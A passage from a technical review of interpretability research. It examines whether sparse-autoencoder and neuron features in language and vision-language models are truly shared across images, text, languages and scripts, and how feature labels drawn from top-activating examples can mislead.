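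At layer 12, a feature for cloud computing and infrastructure was active on 89 of 100 pictures of clouds. Clouds in the sky have little in common with servers besides the word, so the adapter may have connected the pictures to the word "cloud" rather than to its meaning. However, the feature's description was generated automatically and may be too narrow. Words with two unrelated meanings would make a good test. If photographs of the bird called a crane activate features for construction sites, the link depends on the word.

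Chen and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to name a picture's category from its active features, and the classifier did almost as well as one using LLaVA's image encoder directly. This shows that the features preserve information about the picture, but not that each one keeps its meaning, since a classifier can also use responses that are consistent but unrelated to that meaning.

Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) sorted 352,256 neurons in LLaVA into visual, text, multimodal and unknown in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*. One neuron was active on the donuts in a photograph and on the word "doughnuts" in the description. But the researchers classified each neuron by the 50 examples that activated it most, and these came from the image descriptions LLaVA had been trained on. They also presented the picture and text together, so the activity at the word "doughnuts"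 may partly come from the photograph before it. Presenting the description without the photograph would remove that possibility.

### Withholding the word "bird"

If captions only connect pictures to what a language model already knows, the model shouldn't need a caption for every concept. In *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*, Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026) tested this by training adapters on names such as "parrot" and "koala" while withholding broader words such as "bird" and "animal".

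The researchers used 17,336 photographs of objects in 1,216 narrow categories, grouped into 53 broad ones. The image encoder was DINOv2, which had learned from images alone, without captions or category labels. The language models were versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. The researchers froze the encoder and language models and trained only the adapter, using yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a koala in this image?"

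In the strictest condition, none of the 53 broad words, such as "bird", appeared in the adapter's training. The models still recognized the broad categories in new photographs at above-chance levels. For example, they could say that a picture of a sparrow contained a bird. The language models had learned the categories from text. On text-only questions about whether one thing is a type of another, the larger language model scored 88.5 out of 100 on a measure that weighs "yes" and "no" equally, compared with 46.7 for always giving the more common answer.

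Simple association could explain this, with the adapter linking the photograph to "sparrow" and the language model linking "sparrow" to "bird". To test that, the researchers scrambled the names. In one version, they paired "cardinal" with pictures of hummus and "parrot" with bandages. In another, they moved names only within a broad category, so "cardinal" went with eagles and "parrot" with pheasants.

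A chain of word links predicts the same result both times. Whatever the model has learned to call a cardinal, it should also call a bird. But the models generalized only when the names stayed within their category, and performed at chance when they didn't. So the visual resemblance among birds matters. The adapter appears to send pictures that look alike to the same region of the language model's space, and this works if the words in that region are also related. (This assumes that the adapter learned the hummus and bandage names about as well as the others.)

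This resembles Conneau and colleagues' word maps, where 5,000 known translations were enough to place many other words. Here, names for narrow categories are enough to place a broad word that was absent from the adapter's training. Captions are still essential, because every training photograph came with its narrow name.

Xu and colleagues also tried an image encoder trained on captions and found no significant difference. They call the two encoders statistically equivalent, which is too strong, because their test may have lacked the power to detect a difference. But the effect didn't require captions in the encoder's training.

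### Training without pairs

The networks in *Better Together* had no captions. The evidence for shared neurons comes from 690 clips from television shows, each with a transcript and a label for whether the words were sarcastic. Gupta and colleagues used numerical descriptions of the video and text from existing programs instead of the raw data. They passed the two media in separate batches through one small network, which learned to predict the next part of each sequence. The network received no information about which words belonged to which clip.

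After training, the researchers put clips and words back together. For each neuron $j$, they recorded its activity $z^{(v)}_{ij}$ on the images of clip $i$ and its activity $z^{(t)}_{ij}$ on the words, and correlated the two over all clips:

$$r_j=\text{corr}_i\left(z^{(v)}_{ij},\,z^{(t)}_{ij}\right)$$

A neuron's correlation is 1 if its activity on the images rises and falls exactly in step with its activity on the words, and 0 if the two are unrelated. For non-sarcastic clips, the highest correlations were about 0.6 to 0.8. Several neurons exceeded the highest correlation of any neuron in an untrained network, which is a fair baseline for a search through many neurons. The correlations also grew during training.

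Some of the leading neurons had strong negative correlations. Gupta and colleagues suggest that these neurons encode the same pattern with the opposite sign. Even if they do, a neuron that is active on a clip's images but inactive on its words doesn't satisfy the invariance claim.

Although the network's training data was unpaired, the images and words came from the same clips, so most images had their true partner somewhere in the text data, much as in Leino and Tiedemann's model without parallel data. The two sets also had the same shows, speakers and scenes in the same proportions. Longer clips tend to have more frames and more words, so a neuron that tracked length could show a high correlation without representing any content. The lower correlations for sarcastic clips are some evidence against this, because length alone doesn't obviously explain them. A better baseline would match each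 clip with words the same person spoke in another clip of similar length.

The hidden pairing is easier to see in the image classification experiments. Gupta and colleagues trained one classifier on both photographs and sentences, with no sentence describing a particular photograph. But the sentences for each category, such as "a photo of a" followed by its name, had the same label as its pictures. If photographs of Birman cats and sentences about them both have label 7, the classifier learns which name goes with which pictures. The sentences are therefore captions for whole categories instead of individual pictures. In the main experiments, the classifier even started from the average text vector of each category.

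They also ran a control with unrelated text. The table gives accuracy at recognizing scenes.

| Training data | One picture per category | 16 pictures per category |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures only | 34.2% | 67.4% |
| Pictures and sentences about cars | 35.3% | 67.3% |
| Pictures and sentences about the scenes | 41.8% | 69.2% |

So the benefit depends on the text being related to the pictures. It could come from the shared subject matter or the shared label, and the sentences about cars can't distinguish between these because they removed both. Keeping the scene descriptions but giving them the wrong labels would separate the two. The neurons from the television clips are better evidence that features can be shared without paired text and pictures, since that network received no labels, but the network was small and the clips came from one small collection.

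### New nouns that only a picture makes plural

In *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (September 2026), Studdiford and Misra tested whether models already trained on many pictures with text can apply what they know to a word they have never encountered.

Their test case is grammatical number. A model can learn from text that "dogs" is plural because "dogs" often appears with "are" and "these". To rule out such text cues for a new noun, the researchers added two tokens, "wug" and "wugs", to versions of Qwen3-VL with 2 and 4 billion parameters. The model received each token as a single unit without spelling, so it couldn't use the final "s". The vectors for both tokens started at random points around the average vector of 28 singular nouns and their plurals. The researchers then froze the rest of the model and trained only these two vectors.

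The training pictures showed one imaginary creature for "wug" and two for "wugs". The captions were identical apart from the new word, as in "Look at the wug" and "Look at the wugs", so no verb, article or number word indicated which was plural. In a comparison condition without pictures, the sentences did contain such clues, as in "The wugs shook their tails". Each condition had 30 training items, and the researchers repeated the training from 50 random starting points.

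The decision to stop training in the picture condition depended on how well the model matched the right word to new pictures, not on how well it chose verbs. The procedure therefore did not select for grammatical agreement, which the final test measured.

The behavioral evidence comes from 2,800 pairs of sentences that differed only in the verb, as in "The tiny wugs near the table is" and "The tiny wugs near the table are". Up to three other nouns stood between the subject and the verb, each singular if the subject was plural and vice versa. After learning from pictures, the smaller model chose the correct verb in 74.4% of cases, compared with 67.4% with a different creature, 69.5% with plain pink blobs, and 50% expected from guessing. Both models stayed above chance however many nouns intervened, but they did worse as more were added and never did as well as they did with real nouns.

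In a few examples, the model also wrote the new words itself. It continued a sentence about "one" creature with "wug" and a sentence about "three" with "wugs". It failed on "Then I drew four more", where it ended the sentence after "more".

Part of the *internal* evidence concerns where the new vectors went. Studdiford and Misra averaged the vectors of 500 singular nouns ($v_{\text{sg}}$) and of their plurals ($v_{\text{pl}}$), and measured how far each new word moved along the line between the averages:

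$$\text{movement}=(e_{\text{final}}-e_{\text{initial}})\cdot\frac{v_{\text{sg}}-v_{\text{pl}}}{\lVert v_{\text{sg}}-v_{\text{pl}}\rVert}$$

A positive value means movement towards the singular nouns. In the smaller model, "wug" moved by 0.164 and "wugs" by −0.118 after training with pictures. After training with informative sentences, the figures were 0.088 and −0.051. All four movements were in the right direction. The two conditions used different sentences and different stopping rules, so the larger movements after training with pictures don't show that pictures taught number better.

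The rest of the internal evidence comes from interventions. Before adding the new words, the researchers used real nouns to locate the activity that controls agreement. The most effective of their four methods learns a single direction $\mathbf{a}$, then replaces how far the activity for one sentence extends along it with the value from another sentence:

$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}_{\text{base}}+\left(\mathbf{h}_{\text{source}}\cdot\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{h}_{\text{base}}\cdot\mathbf{a}\right)\mathbf{a}$$

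If "dog" has a value of 2 along this direction and "dogs" has −3, the method changes 2 to −3 and leaves everything else unchanged. The score is the change in the log odds of "are" versus "is". If "is" falls from 80% to 10% and "are" rises from 10% to 80%, the score is $\ln(8\times 8)\approx 4.2$.

The directions and components found with real nouns also worked on the new nouns. In a statistical model of the results, the baseline score was about 4.3, and learning nouns from pictures instead of sentences lowered it by only 0.07, with a standard error of 0.15, so a large difference is unlikely. In a repeat with four other pairs of vectors, one of the methods worked less well for nouns learned from pictures when other nouns came in between.

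This is good evidence that the models represent number as something that nouns have in common. "Wugs" had never appeared with a plural verb, yet the model gave it one. A plausible account of how this happens depends on a detail of these models, which use the same vector to read a word and to predict it:

1. When the model receives a picture of two creatures and the words "Look at the", it already expects a plural noun.
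2. Training makes "wugs" more likely at that point by moving its vector towards the model's current activity.
3. The same activity favors "dogs", "cats" and other plurals, so "wugs" moves towards them as well.
4. When the model later reads "wugs" as a subject, the later layers treat it like any other plural and favor "are".

The expectation in the first step probably came from earlier training on pictures of several dogs with text that called them "dogs". The experiment removes co-occurrence for the new noun but not for earlier nouns. It shows that the model has learned to connect *several things in a picture* with *plural*, so the link also applies to nouns that weren't used to learn it. To find out whether that link needs captions, researchers would have to train a model on images without any plural captions and then teach it "wugs".

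The study covers only English and two small models from one family. Grammatical number is also an unusually simple property, with two values and a large effect on the surrounding words. Finding a direction that separates singular from plural doesn't show that the same model has a single direction for bridges or deception.

### One concept, two directions

Studies of whole dictionaries find much less sharing than the best-known examples suggest. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained sparse autoencoders on images and captions from four models, three of them contrastive. They gave each feature $i$ a modality score, where $z_i$ is its activity:

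$$\text{score}_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{images}}[z_i]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{images}}[z_i]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{text}}[z_i]}$$

A feature scores 1 if it is active only on images and 0 if it is active only on text. A feature with an average activity of 0.3 on images and 0.1 on text scores 0.75. In all four models, most features scored close to 0 or 1, and the features that contributed most were even more likely to do so.

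The scores probably exaggerate the separation. The autoencoder keeps only the strongest responses and sets the rest to zero. Suppose the cut-off is 0.28, and a direction has a response of 0.30 to photographs of baseball and 0.26 to captions about it. The feature is then active on every photograph and none of the captions, so it scores 1 although the underlying responses are nearly equal. Papadimitriou and colleagues found evidence of this when they used each feature's direction to tell images from text. Many directions did little better than chance, especially in CLIP. But many of the most heavily used ones separated images from text very well, so the cut-off explains only part of the result.

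They also looked for image features related to text features, such as an image feature for surfboards and several text features for descriptions of them. The *bridge score* of an image feature and a text feature is how strongly they activate together on matching images and captions, multiplied by the cosine similarity of their directions. A high score means that the two features are related, but not that either one responds to both media.

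Another measure applies to individual coordinates of CLIP's output. In *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025) computed the image's share of each coordinate's total activity for an image and its caption, then averaged these shares over more than 10,000 pairs. They classed coordinates with averages far above the mean as image-dominant, those far below as text-dominant, and the rest as cross-modal.

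Yan and colleagues tested these classes by deleting coordinates and retraining a classifier on the rest. Deleting the 426 image-dominant coordinates lowered accuracy on images from 77.6% to 75.0%, compared with 75.7% after deleting 426 random coordinates. Deleting the 554 text-dominant coordinates lowered accuracy on text from 71.3% to 68.3%, compared with 69.3% after a random deletion. So the classes capture a real but small difference. Their sizes are also puzzling, because Yan and colleagues call the cross-modal coordinates the majority, but only 44 of the 1,024 are left for that class. The stated cut-off of one standard deviation can't produce such a split.

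Neither measure tests for shared meaning. A feature that responded equally to baseball in pictures and to trains in text would score about one half on both.

Lee, Kwon and colleagues come closer to testing meaning in *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026). For each of four contrastive models, they trained one autoencoder on image vectors and another on text vectors. They then matched image features with text features that tended to be active on the same image–caption pairs, and compared their directions. If a model had one direction per concept, matched features should have the same direction.

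In CLIP, image and text features that were active together usually didn't point in the same direction. An image feature and a text feature for baseball had a correlation of 0.67 in their activity, but the angle between them was about 54 degrees (a cosine of 0.58). For a pair about police officers, the angle was 60 degrees. Even pairs with a correlation of at least 0.8 typically pointed in noticeably different directions. These features are still related, because unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions would be nearly at right angles.

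Part of the gap may come from the method. Papadimitriou and colleagues found that two dictionaries trained on the same activity from different random starts had an average similarity of 0.16, though it was 0.92 for the 512 most-used features. Rare features could therefore differ between Lee and colleagues' two dictionaries even if the model had a single direction for the concept. Features with correlated activity can also differ in meaning. For example, an image feature for grass fields and a text feature for the word "baseball" would often be active on the same pairs.

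If the directions do differ, it is easy to see why a dictionary trained on both media would separate them. Let $\rho$ be the cosine between the image direction and the text direction. As Lee and colleagues show, a single feature halfway between them leaves a fraction

$$\frac{1-\rho}{2}$$

of the squared strength unexplained in each medium. With $\rho=0.58$, that is 21%, while two separate features leave nothing unexplained. A small dictionary may still have to merge them, so the number of features that look shared depends partly on how much room the dictionary has.

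A feature can look shared even when text and images represent a concept along different directions. A feature learned only from text, at an angle of 54 degrees to the image direction, would still pick up 58% of the concept's strength in a picture. Anthropic's finding that a Golden Gate Bridge feature learned from text also responds to pictures of the bridge is therefore compatible with Lee and colleagues' result. To tell whether there is one direction or two, researchers need to learn features from each medium separately and compare them.

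Lee and colleagues also show that captions help match image features to text features once both exist. They trained separate image and text dictionaries on CLIP and tried to find the right caption for a picture from the active features. Because the two dictionaries number their features differently, the correct caption almost never came first. After the researchers matched the features by their activity on captioned images, it came first 16.0% of the time, compared with 6.1% for a single dictionary trained on both media. The matching renumbered the features without changing their directions. Schnaus and colleagues matched whole images and texts by comparing distances within each medium, and doing the same for features would show whether matching them also requires captions.

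## Do the strongest examples show what a feature responds to?

Researchers give a feature a name like "baseball" or "Golden Gate Bridge" after looking at a short list of the texts or pictures that activated it most. They then rely on that name when they claim the feature is multilingual or multimodal. If the list is misleading, they may try to explain sharing across languages or between text and images that doesn't exist, or overlook real sharing.

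### How a feature gets its label

For each feature they discuss, Templeton and colleagues print examples from the 20 texts in their dataset that activate it most, and link to a larger random sample. Nobody can read even 20 examples for each of several million features, so researchers usually have a language model write the labels. The open-source system that Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* works in three steps:

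1. Run ten million tokens of web text through the model and record where each feature is active.
2. Show a second language model 40 short passages that activate the feature, with the activating words marked, and ask for a brief description.
3. Give a scoring model the description and a mix of other passages, and ask which of them activate the feature.

The labels cost about $200 per million features. Public directories have similar labels for many open models, and researchers looking for a "deception" feature often start by searching one of these directories.

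A label can be wrong because the feature lacks specificity and is also active on other things. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) repeated some of Anthropic's experiments on the open model Llama 3.1 and named their paper *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* after such a case. The feature can also lack sensitivity, which means it stays inactive on some of what the label names. For example, a feature labeled "dogs" might respond only to English text about dogs.

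Strong examples can expose a lack of specificity but not a lack of sensitivity. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate this with a neuron that is active on two pictures of dogs and one of a cat, but not on pictures of a bear, a monkey or a flamingo.

| Proposed label | Active pictures that fit the label | Pictures fitting the label that are active | Overlap |
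|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 1 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1.00 |
| Animal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 6 | 0.50 |

Someone who looks only at the active pictures can't tell whether the neuron responds to pets or to animals, because both labels fit all three. Similarly, if the top 20 texts for a feature are all in English and all about dogs, "dogs" and "dogs in English text" both fit. Only texts chosen for being about dogs, whether or not they activate the feature, can separate the two labels. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 ways of scoring labels and found that only five reliably penalized labels that were too broad or too narrow. Scores based only on strongly activating inputs failed, as did those based on a mix of top examples and random ones.

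### Features that miss their own kind of text

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often features are inactive where they should be active. They gave a language model 15 passages that activated a feature, including the ten that activated it most strongly, and had it write ten new passages of the same kind. They checked how many of these activated the feature. They didn't write a label for the feature, so a badly worded label couldn't cause a failure.

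Most features did well, but of the 1,347 whose labels had scored at least 0.9 out of 1 on a standard test, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. People compared 62 of the failed passages with the originals, without knowing which were which, and judged 79% indistinguishable from real examples, close to the 83% for passages that did activate the feature. So most failures happened because the features didn't respond to suitable passages, not because the writing model produced unsuitable ones.

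Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries of about 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in dictionaries of a million. Anthropic's largest dictionary has 34 million, though nobody has shown that the decline continues that far. Tian and colleagues left out rare features and those that didn't respond to shortened passages. These exclusions removed more than half of the features in the wide dictionaries, so the averages describe the easier cases.

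A feature can therefore be inactive on a Greek sentence for reasons unrelated to the language. To attribute the inactivity to Greek, researchers have to know how often the feature is also inactive on English sentences with the same content.

### The neuron that changed its meaning

The worry about top examples goes back to an experiment on BERT, Google's 2018 language model. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) took 624,712 sentences from four sources: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and novels. For each sentence, they recorded the 768 numbers in BERT's last layer that summarize it. They treated each number as a neuron and listed the ten sentences from each source on which it was highest.

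On Quora, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly were questions about what a song means. In one of the Wikipedia sets, they described historical events and began with a date, and in the novels, they described someone taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Someone who saw only one of these lists could have labeled the neuron confidently. Across the four sources, the researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

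The researchers also tested whether people would find a pattern in any list of sentences. Two annotators read each list of ten without knowing whether it contained top examples or random sentences. Both found a pattern in 20 of 25 lists from neurons and in only 4 of 29 lists of random sentences. But they also found one in 27 of 33 lists from random directions, which the researchers had drawn without regard to what BERT might represent. A coherent list of top examples is therefore poor evidence that a direction represents anything.

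Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons for the illusion. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the neighbors of the sentence that extends furthest in a direction tend to extend nearly as far, which makes the list look coherent. The four sources also occupy different regions of the space, so different clusters rank highest in each. Finally, some annotators saw patterns much more readily than others, with averages ranging from about one pattern for every two lists to more than one per list.

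These were neurons and random directions, not features from a sparse autoencoder, which learns directions that are each active on few inputs. The illusion may be weaker for such features. But the geometric reasons for it could apply to any direction, and text in another language is at least as distinct a source as novels. A feature that marks antonyms in English might mark something else in Korean, and the strongest English examples wouldn't show this.

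Pooling all the text is not enough either. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared a neuron's top ten sentences from two sources, the activation ranges overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other 62% of cases, every top sentence from one source activated the neuron more than any sentence from the other. A pooled top ten would then come entirely from the stronger source and would not show the other source's pattern.

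### How sampling changes the label

Paulo and colleagues compared feature labels based on the strongest examples with labels based on examples from the whole range of activation. For each of more than 500 features, they scored the labels on 100 passages that activated the feature, ten from each tenth of the range, and 100 that didn't. Labels from the strongest examples were better at rejecting passages that don't activate the feature, but they missed more of those that do, especially those that activate it weakly. Labels from the whole range covered more of it but were sometimes too broad to be informative. The researchers wouldn't have seen that the first kind of label missed weaker passages if they had scored the labels only on the strongest ones.

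*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a feature whose strongest examples concern nuclear weapons, while weaker ones concern international conflict in general. Another feature seems to stand for the Space Shuttle, but it also activates, less strongly, on the word "shuttle" in a text unrelated to space and on the name of the aircraft carrier USS *Enterprise*.

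It's debatable whether weak activity is part of a feature's meaning. The same paper describes it as noisier, so a researcher might reasonably ignore it. But if a feature responds less strongly in other languages than in English, its activity in those languages will be among the weak examples, and ignoring them would discard the evidence that the feature is shared. Researchers can tell noise from sharing by comparing the feature's activity on Greek text about the concept with its activity on unrelated Greek text, since noise should be about equal on both.

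Some newer methods also use examples with weaker activity. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) samples sentences at several high percentiles of a feature's activity, clusters them by meaning and labels each cluster separately, so a feature can have several labels. *Circuit Insights* (2025) groups examples by the earlier features that contributed to the activity. It reports that when a feature has a dominant and a lesser meaning, labels from top examples almost always recover only the dominant one. For a feature that responds mostly to English, the lesser meaning could be the same concept in every other language. PRISM would still miss a language whose examples all fall below the percentiles it samples.

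The scores used to pick out good features are unstable too. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues had a language model label about 250 features in each of two models, then scored the labels in four ways. They repeated this with new random draws of examples from the same text. On three of the four scores, the ten best features overlapped between draws no more than chance would predict. This instability doesn't show up in averages. Even across four different bodies of text, the average for one score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 in the smaller model, while individual features moved up and down the ranking.

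The wording of the labels stayed similar, at least by automatic measures, so this is stronger evidence against rankings than against labels. It still matters here because published examples of multilingual features are usually chosen for their clarity. Templeton and colleagues say they chose the bridge feature and three others for their straightforward interpretations, and don't present them as typical.

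### Languages that don't reach the top 20

Even a perfectly multilingual feature can have a list of top examples in a single language. Suppose that 2% of a corpus is in Greek and that a feature responds to its concept equally strongly in every language. If the concept is equally common in each, every place in the top 20 has a 2% chance of going to a Greek text. The probability that none of them does is

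$$0.98^{20}\approx 0.67$$

Greek is absent from the top 20 examples about two times in three. A researcher would have to read 149 examples to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A language that makes up 0.25% of the corpus has a 95% chance of being absent from the top 20.

Greek texts are much less likely to appear in a top-20 list if the feature responds even slightly less strongly to Greek, because the list draws on the extreme end of the range. Suppose the feature's strength follows the same bell curve in both languages, but with the Greek average half a standard deviation lower. Only about 0.2% of the texts more than four standard deviations above the English average are then in Greek, instead of the 2% there would be if the averages were equal. Greek is absent from the top 20 about 96% of the time, even though the feature's typical response to Greek is nearly as strong as its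 response to English.

A list of only English examples is therefore almost no evidence that a feature is specific to English. The same bias would affect a language-entropy score like that of Harrasse and colleagues if they calculated it from top examples instead of a general sample.

Researchers could address this by making a separate list for each language, but they would also have to report how strong the activity is and mix in lists of random texts, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did. Each list always has 20 entries, even if the feature barely responds to the language, and the entries may look coherent when they mean nothing, as they did for random directions in BERT.

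### Chance matches among millions of features

Researchers can also go wrong by searching for features that are active on two forms of a concept, such as a sentence about a bridge and a photograph of one. About 12 million features in Anthropic's largest dictionary were active at least occasionally. Suppose that each is active on one input in 1,000, and that its activity on the sentence is unrelated to its activity on the photograph. The expected number active on both is

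$$12{,}000{,}000\times 0.001\times 0.001=12$$

A search would therefore find a dozen features that seem to connect text and images, even if the model made no such connection. A resourceful reader could probably think of a plausible label for some of them.

Testing these 12 features on a second photograph and a second sentence about bridges would rule them out, because each has only a one-in-a-million chance of being active on both. Common features are harder to rule out. If 10,000 features are each active on a tenth of all inputs, about 100 of them will be active on both inputs in the first pair, and about one of those will be active on both inputs in the second pair as well. Testing several new pairs is therefore better than testing one. Testing unrelated inputs also helps, because a common feature will often be active on those too.

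Researchers should choose a feature using one set of inputs and test it on another. Oikarinen and colleagues likewise say that labels should be tested on different data from the data used to write them. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports such a test for the 100 most important features in one version of the open model Pythia. The labels scored only between 0.55 and 0.67 at predicting the features' activity on new passages, where guessing would score 0.5. The scores rose to between 0.73 and 0.74 when the researchers routed the direction of greatest variation in the model's activity around the autoencoder.

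Templeton and colleagues' bridge feature does well by this standard. They could recognize it from English text alone, so the Wikipedia sentences in six other languages were a new test. The danger is greater for studies that search a whole dictionary for features active in two languages and then count the matches as evidence of sharing.

### One language in two scripts

In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) tested features on equivalent texts in different forms instead of starting from top examples. The study uses Serbian, which has both a Cyrillic and a Latin script. A fixed rule converts one script into the other without loss, so a sentence can change script while its words, grammar and meaning stay the same.

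Karne took 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian Cyrillic from FLORES+, a collection of professional translations, and converted the Serbian into Latin letters. Claude Opus 4.6 paraphrased the English sentences and translated the paraphrases, and two native speakers of each language checked them and corrected the poor ones. Karne also paired each sentence with an unrelated one of similar length. Karne ran the texts through Gemma 3, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters and 62 layers, and compared the sets of features active at the last token of each text. The model's autoencoders had 16,384 features per layer.

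| What differs | Texts compared | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin letters | 0.73 |
| Wording | English sentence and English paraphrase | 0.63 |
| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 |
| Script, wording and language | English sentence and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 |
| All of these and meaning | English sentence and unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 |

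Comparing an English sentence with a Russian paraphrase isolates meaning. The overlap between them was three times as high as for unrelated sentences, and it peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers.

The baseline of 0.13 may look surprisingly high. Karne chose autoencoders with roughly 10 to 20 active features per token. If two texts each activated 15 of the 16,384 features independently and at random, they would share

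$$\frac{15\times 15}{16{,}384}\approx 0.014$$

features on average. Since the two sets together contain about 30 features, the overlap would be about 0.0005. The measured baseline is more than 250 times that. With 15 active features per text, an overlap of 0.13 means that unrelated sentences share three or four features, and 0.39 means that an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase share eight or nine. A researcher who compared 0.39 with the theoretical figure would credit all of these to meaning, when unrelated sentences already share nearly half as many.

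The features that unrelated sentences share may have little to do with content. The last token in most of these texts is presumably a full stop, so features for punctuation or the end of a sentence would appear in nearly every set. Researchers therefore have to measure the baseline on real sentences.

Karne concludes that the features encode abstract meaning. Much of the overlap does remain when script, wording and language all change, and the same ordering of conditions appeared in smaller Gemma models and in Llama 3.1. But the texts also share numbers, because Karne's instructions for the paraphrases required them to stay the same, and digits are usually the same tokens in English and Russian. Karne also had no control over Gemma's training data, which could have included many English–Russian translations and perhaps some of these sentences, since earlier versions of FLORES have been public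 since 2021. So the overlap could come from learned associations as well as from abstraction.

### Where the labels stop working

Karne then tested individual features at the four layers for which Neuronpedia, a public directory, has labels. Claude Sonnet wrote the labels, and a separate classifier removed those that described spelling, grammar or a particular language instead of content. A feature qualified for a sentence if it was active on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase. The *miss rate* is the percentage of these feature–sentence pairs in which the feature was inactive on another version of the sentence.

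| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, features failed to activate on the Serbian Cyrillic version almost five times as often as on the English paraphrase. For instance, a feature labeled "Olympic athletes" was active on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Serbian Latin, but not in Serbian Cyrillic. A reader couldn't tell this from the label. If a feature for deception behaved the same way, a monitor that relied on it would miss some Serbian text that it would detect in English.

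These numbers also give the invariance claim some support. Features at layer 53 were active on 65% of the Serbian Cyrillic versions but on only about 4% of unrelated sentences in Serbian Cyrillic. So they respond to the content in a script that Karne never used to select them, though less reliably than in English. Features at layer 16 were active on more than a fifth of unrelated sentences, so many of them respond to far more than their labels suggest.

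The results also depend on the layer. Layer 53 is near the output, where models prepare the next word in a particular language and script. Lindsey and colleagues also found little sharing near the output in Claude. At layer 31, halfway through Gemma, the gap between the two Serbian scripts was only about two points, though features still failed to activate on Serbian more than twice as often as on the English paraphrase.

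### An advantage for English and Russian

Part of the gap between English and Serbian comes from how Karne chose the features. Each was already active on the English original, and an English paraphrase closely resembles that original. Suppose a feature is active on three quarters of the sentences about its concept in every language, and which sentences activate it depends on details that survive rewording but not translation. When the English original activates the feature, nearly all the English paraphrases will too, but only about three quarters of the Serbian versions will. The miss rates would be close to 0% for English and 25% for Serbian, even though the feature is equally sensitive in both languages.

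Karne acknowledges the problem and describes the gaps between languages as upper bounds. Choosing features active in Serbian and Russian, then testing them on English, would show how much of the gap is due to selection. If English still had the fewest misses, the likely reason would be the model's greater familiarity with English.

But the selection also favors shared features. A feature has to be active on the Russian paraphrase to enter the test, which excludes features that respond only to English. The features in the table are therefore the most promising candidates for sharing, and a typical feature with a label like "diseases" could do much worse in Serbian.

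The comparison between the two Serbian scripts avoids this bias, because Karne used neither script for selection. At layer 53, the miss rate for Cyrillic was 1.35 times that for Latin, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.23 to 1.48. Meaning can't explain the difference, because the sentences are identical apart from their letters. Karne suggests that the amount of training text explains it, and the miss rates do rise as the amount of text falls. English accounts for 40% to 45% of the web pages in Common Crawl, Russian for 6% to 7% and Serbian for less than 0.3%, and an estimate from 2016 put about 70% of Serbian text in Latin letters.

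That explanation is plausible, but the order of four items could have other explanations. Gemma splits the same Serbian text into about 15% more tokens in Cyrillic than in Latin letters. Karne found that this difference explains only 3% of the variation in overlap between the scripts. But that figure is an average over all layers, so token counts could still matter more near the output, where the gap is largest. A script with little text also has few translations, so weak sharing for Serbian Cyrillic would fit the paired-data explanation just as well as the idea that the model hasn't yet learned the script thoroughly.

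### What counts as a miss

Some misses occur on sentences that don't contain the concept named in the feature's label. Karne examined 60 misses by hand. The label at least partly described the feature's top examples in 92% of cases, but the named concept was at least partly present in the missed sentence in only 58%. One feature labeled "emergency preparedness" had qualified on a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands. In such cases the feature was responding in English and Russian to something its label doesn't mention, so a miss in Serbian is weak evidence about the labeled concept.

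The experiment is more informative about the features than about their labels. The miss rates hardly changed at most layers when Karne included features whose labels the classifier had rejected, and labels written by a second model, Gemini Flash Lite, gave nearly the same ratio between the scripts. Karne didn't vary the number of top examples behind each label or the languages they came from, so the study can't show that reading only the strongest examples made the labels too broad.

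Measuring only the last token is another limitation. A feature that is active on the word for "skier" in the middle of a Serbian sentence but inactive at the last token would count as a miss. Templeton and colleagues avoided this by averaging the bridge feature's activity over the whole sentence. The features in Karne's autoencoders also switch off completely below a threshold. At layer 31, the median active feature was at 1.67 times its threshold, so a 40% drop in strength would turn off half of the active features. Some of the misses may therefore be responses too weak to pass the threshold.

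Karne also points out that a related, more general feature may activate in place of the missing one. A Serbian sentence about the skier might activate a feature for sport instead of "Olympic athletes", in which case the model has kept much of the content but the dictionary represents it with a different feature. Sparse autoencoders are known to do something similar within English. Tian and colleagues explain that a feature for mathematics may stay inactive on a passage about algebra because a more specific algebra feature is active instead.

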